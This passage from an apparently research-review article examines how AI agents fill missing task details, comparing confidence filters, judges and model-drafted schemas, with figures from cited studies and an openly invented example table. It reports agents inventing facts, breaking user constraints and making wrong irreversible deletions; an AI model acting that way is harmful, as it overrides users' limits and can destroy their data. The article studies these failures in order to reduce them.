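| Keep inferences with confidence above 0.85 | 60.0% |
| Same, with a threshold that changes during training | 67.0% |
| Judge questions the inferences | 72.1% |

Even unchecked guesses helped, which suggests that filling gaps is often useful. The model's own confidence was a weaker filter than the judge, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to systematic overconfidence. A system that acts on inferred values whenever the model's reported confidence is high would therefore act on many wrong ones.

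The judge also reduced the share of conversations with invented facts from 23.5% to 6.5%, and the share that broke a user's or the system's constraints from 17.0% to 5.0%. Breaking constraints in 5% of conversations may be tolerable for a hotel search, where the user sees the result before paying, but not for deleting files.

When 30 people rather than a simulator used the system, its success rate on MultiWOZ fell to 51.2%, but it still did better than the other systems they tried.

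The dialogue state doesn't distinguish values the system inferred from those the user gave. In the Cambridge example, this did little harm because the system mentioned its guesses in its reply, a form of implicit confirmation: "Do you need a hotel reservation for Wednesday?" If it had booked the room without mentioning the date, later checks would have treated Wednesday as the user's own choice.

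### Schemas that a model writes for each task

All of these designs need a person to list the slots. An obvious next step is to have the model draft a schema for each new request and have a program enforce it. For "clean up the old backups", the model might list the machine, the operation, the age limit and the number of copies to keep. The program would then block any deletion until each slot had a value from the user or from an inspection of the machine.

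There is little direct evidence on this idea, but a few systems implement parts of it. For SAGE-Agent's training, Suri and colleagues had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model work out the allowed values of each tool's parameters. It listed all the values if there were 20 or fewer and otherwise estimated their number. Those estimates affect the agent's certainty. If the model estimates 40 possible cities when there are only 4, the agent's certainty about an unknown origin is 1/40 instead of 1/4.

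In *Bridging the Long-Term Gap* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model itself identifies the missing slot. It writes a question about what the task still needs, searches the user's earlier conversations for the answer and then confirms the result with the user. A system might handle "Book my usual flight" this way. With GPT-4o-mini, the method cut the average number of turns from 6.0 to 3.2 and raised success from 88% to 99%, compared with a prompt containing the full history. But the simulated user received a list of the missing and wrong slots, so the experiment doesn't show whether the system could have found every gap without that help.

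*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) comes closest to a schema for each task. The assistant asks questions and then writes a full specification of what it believes the user wants. The researchers represent the true specification as a set of details, each with a weight for its importance, and score the result by

utility = (total weight of the details included) / (total weight of all details)

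Weighting the slots is better than counting them equally, but adding up the weights can hide a serious omission. Suppose the backup task has five details. The machine, the operation and the age limit each have a weight of 3, the number of copies has a weight of 2, and a ban on deleting financial records has a weight of 4. A specification that leaves out only the ban scores 11/15, or 73%, yet following it could break the law. A specification that leaves out a ban should probably score zero.

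A schema drafted by a model also leaves out what the model overlooks. In Huang and colleagues' tests, agents asked in only 5% of the runs where a constraint was missing, and a model that doesn't ask about a retention rule may not list one either. An explicit instruction to list the limits on a task could help, as an instruction to check for missing arguments did in Wang and colleagues' experiment.

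The user can read a drafted schema before the work starts, which isn't possible with a silent check inside the model. Someone who sees four slots for the backup task may notice that none covers legal rules. A developer could also set part of the list in advance, requiring slots for the operation, the object, the environment and any restrictions whenever an action can't be undone, and let the model add the rest.

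### Fewer errors or less harm?

Hybrids improved accuracy in most of these experiments, although the models were often old and the tasks usually had known slots. This doesn't show that hybrids reduce unsafe gap-filling, because a wrong deletion and a wrong search lower accuracy equally.

Suppose two agents each handle 100 requests. An ordinary error has a loss of 1 and a wrong deletion has a loss of 100.

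| | Ordinary errors | Wrong deletions | Accuracy | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 43 | 1 | 56% | 143 |
| Agent B | 36 | 4 | 60% | 436 |

Agent B is more accurate but does three times as much harm. These numbers are invented, but we couldn't use ClarifyBench to tell the two cases apart, or to find out which questions SAGE-Agent dropped when it asked half as many. The user lost nothing if the dropped questions were all about file names, but if some of them came before deletions, the agent may have become more dangerous even as its accuracy rose.

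Genie offers the best reason to expect less harm, since its program controls when the final action runs and the user sees the values first. But Joshi et al. counted completed goals and didn't report how many bad submissions the form prevented. Zhao et al. counted invented facts, which is closer to measuring harm, but didn't report what happened as a result of them. She et al. tested ProvenanceGuard, which traces each argument to a source, only on recorded runs, where it couldn't prevent any harm.

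UnderSpecBench could be used for a better test of hybrid checks. It can detect when a deletion goes too far, but Ji and colleagues ran it only on ordinary agents. Running the same model with and without a hybrid check would show how many of those deletions the check prevents, and including complete requests would show how often the check interrupts unnecessarily. Ji and colleagues also propose requiring confirmation before irreversible actions, but they haven't tested this. It would need only a list of such actions, not a schema for the whole task.
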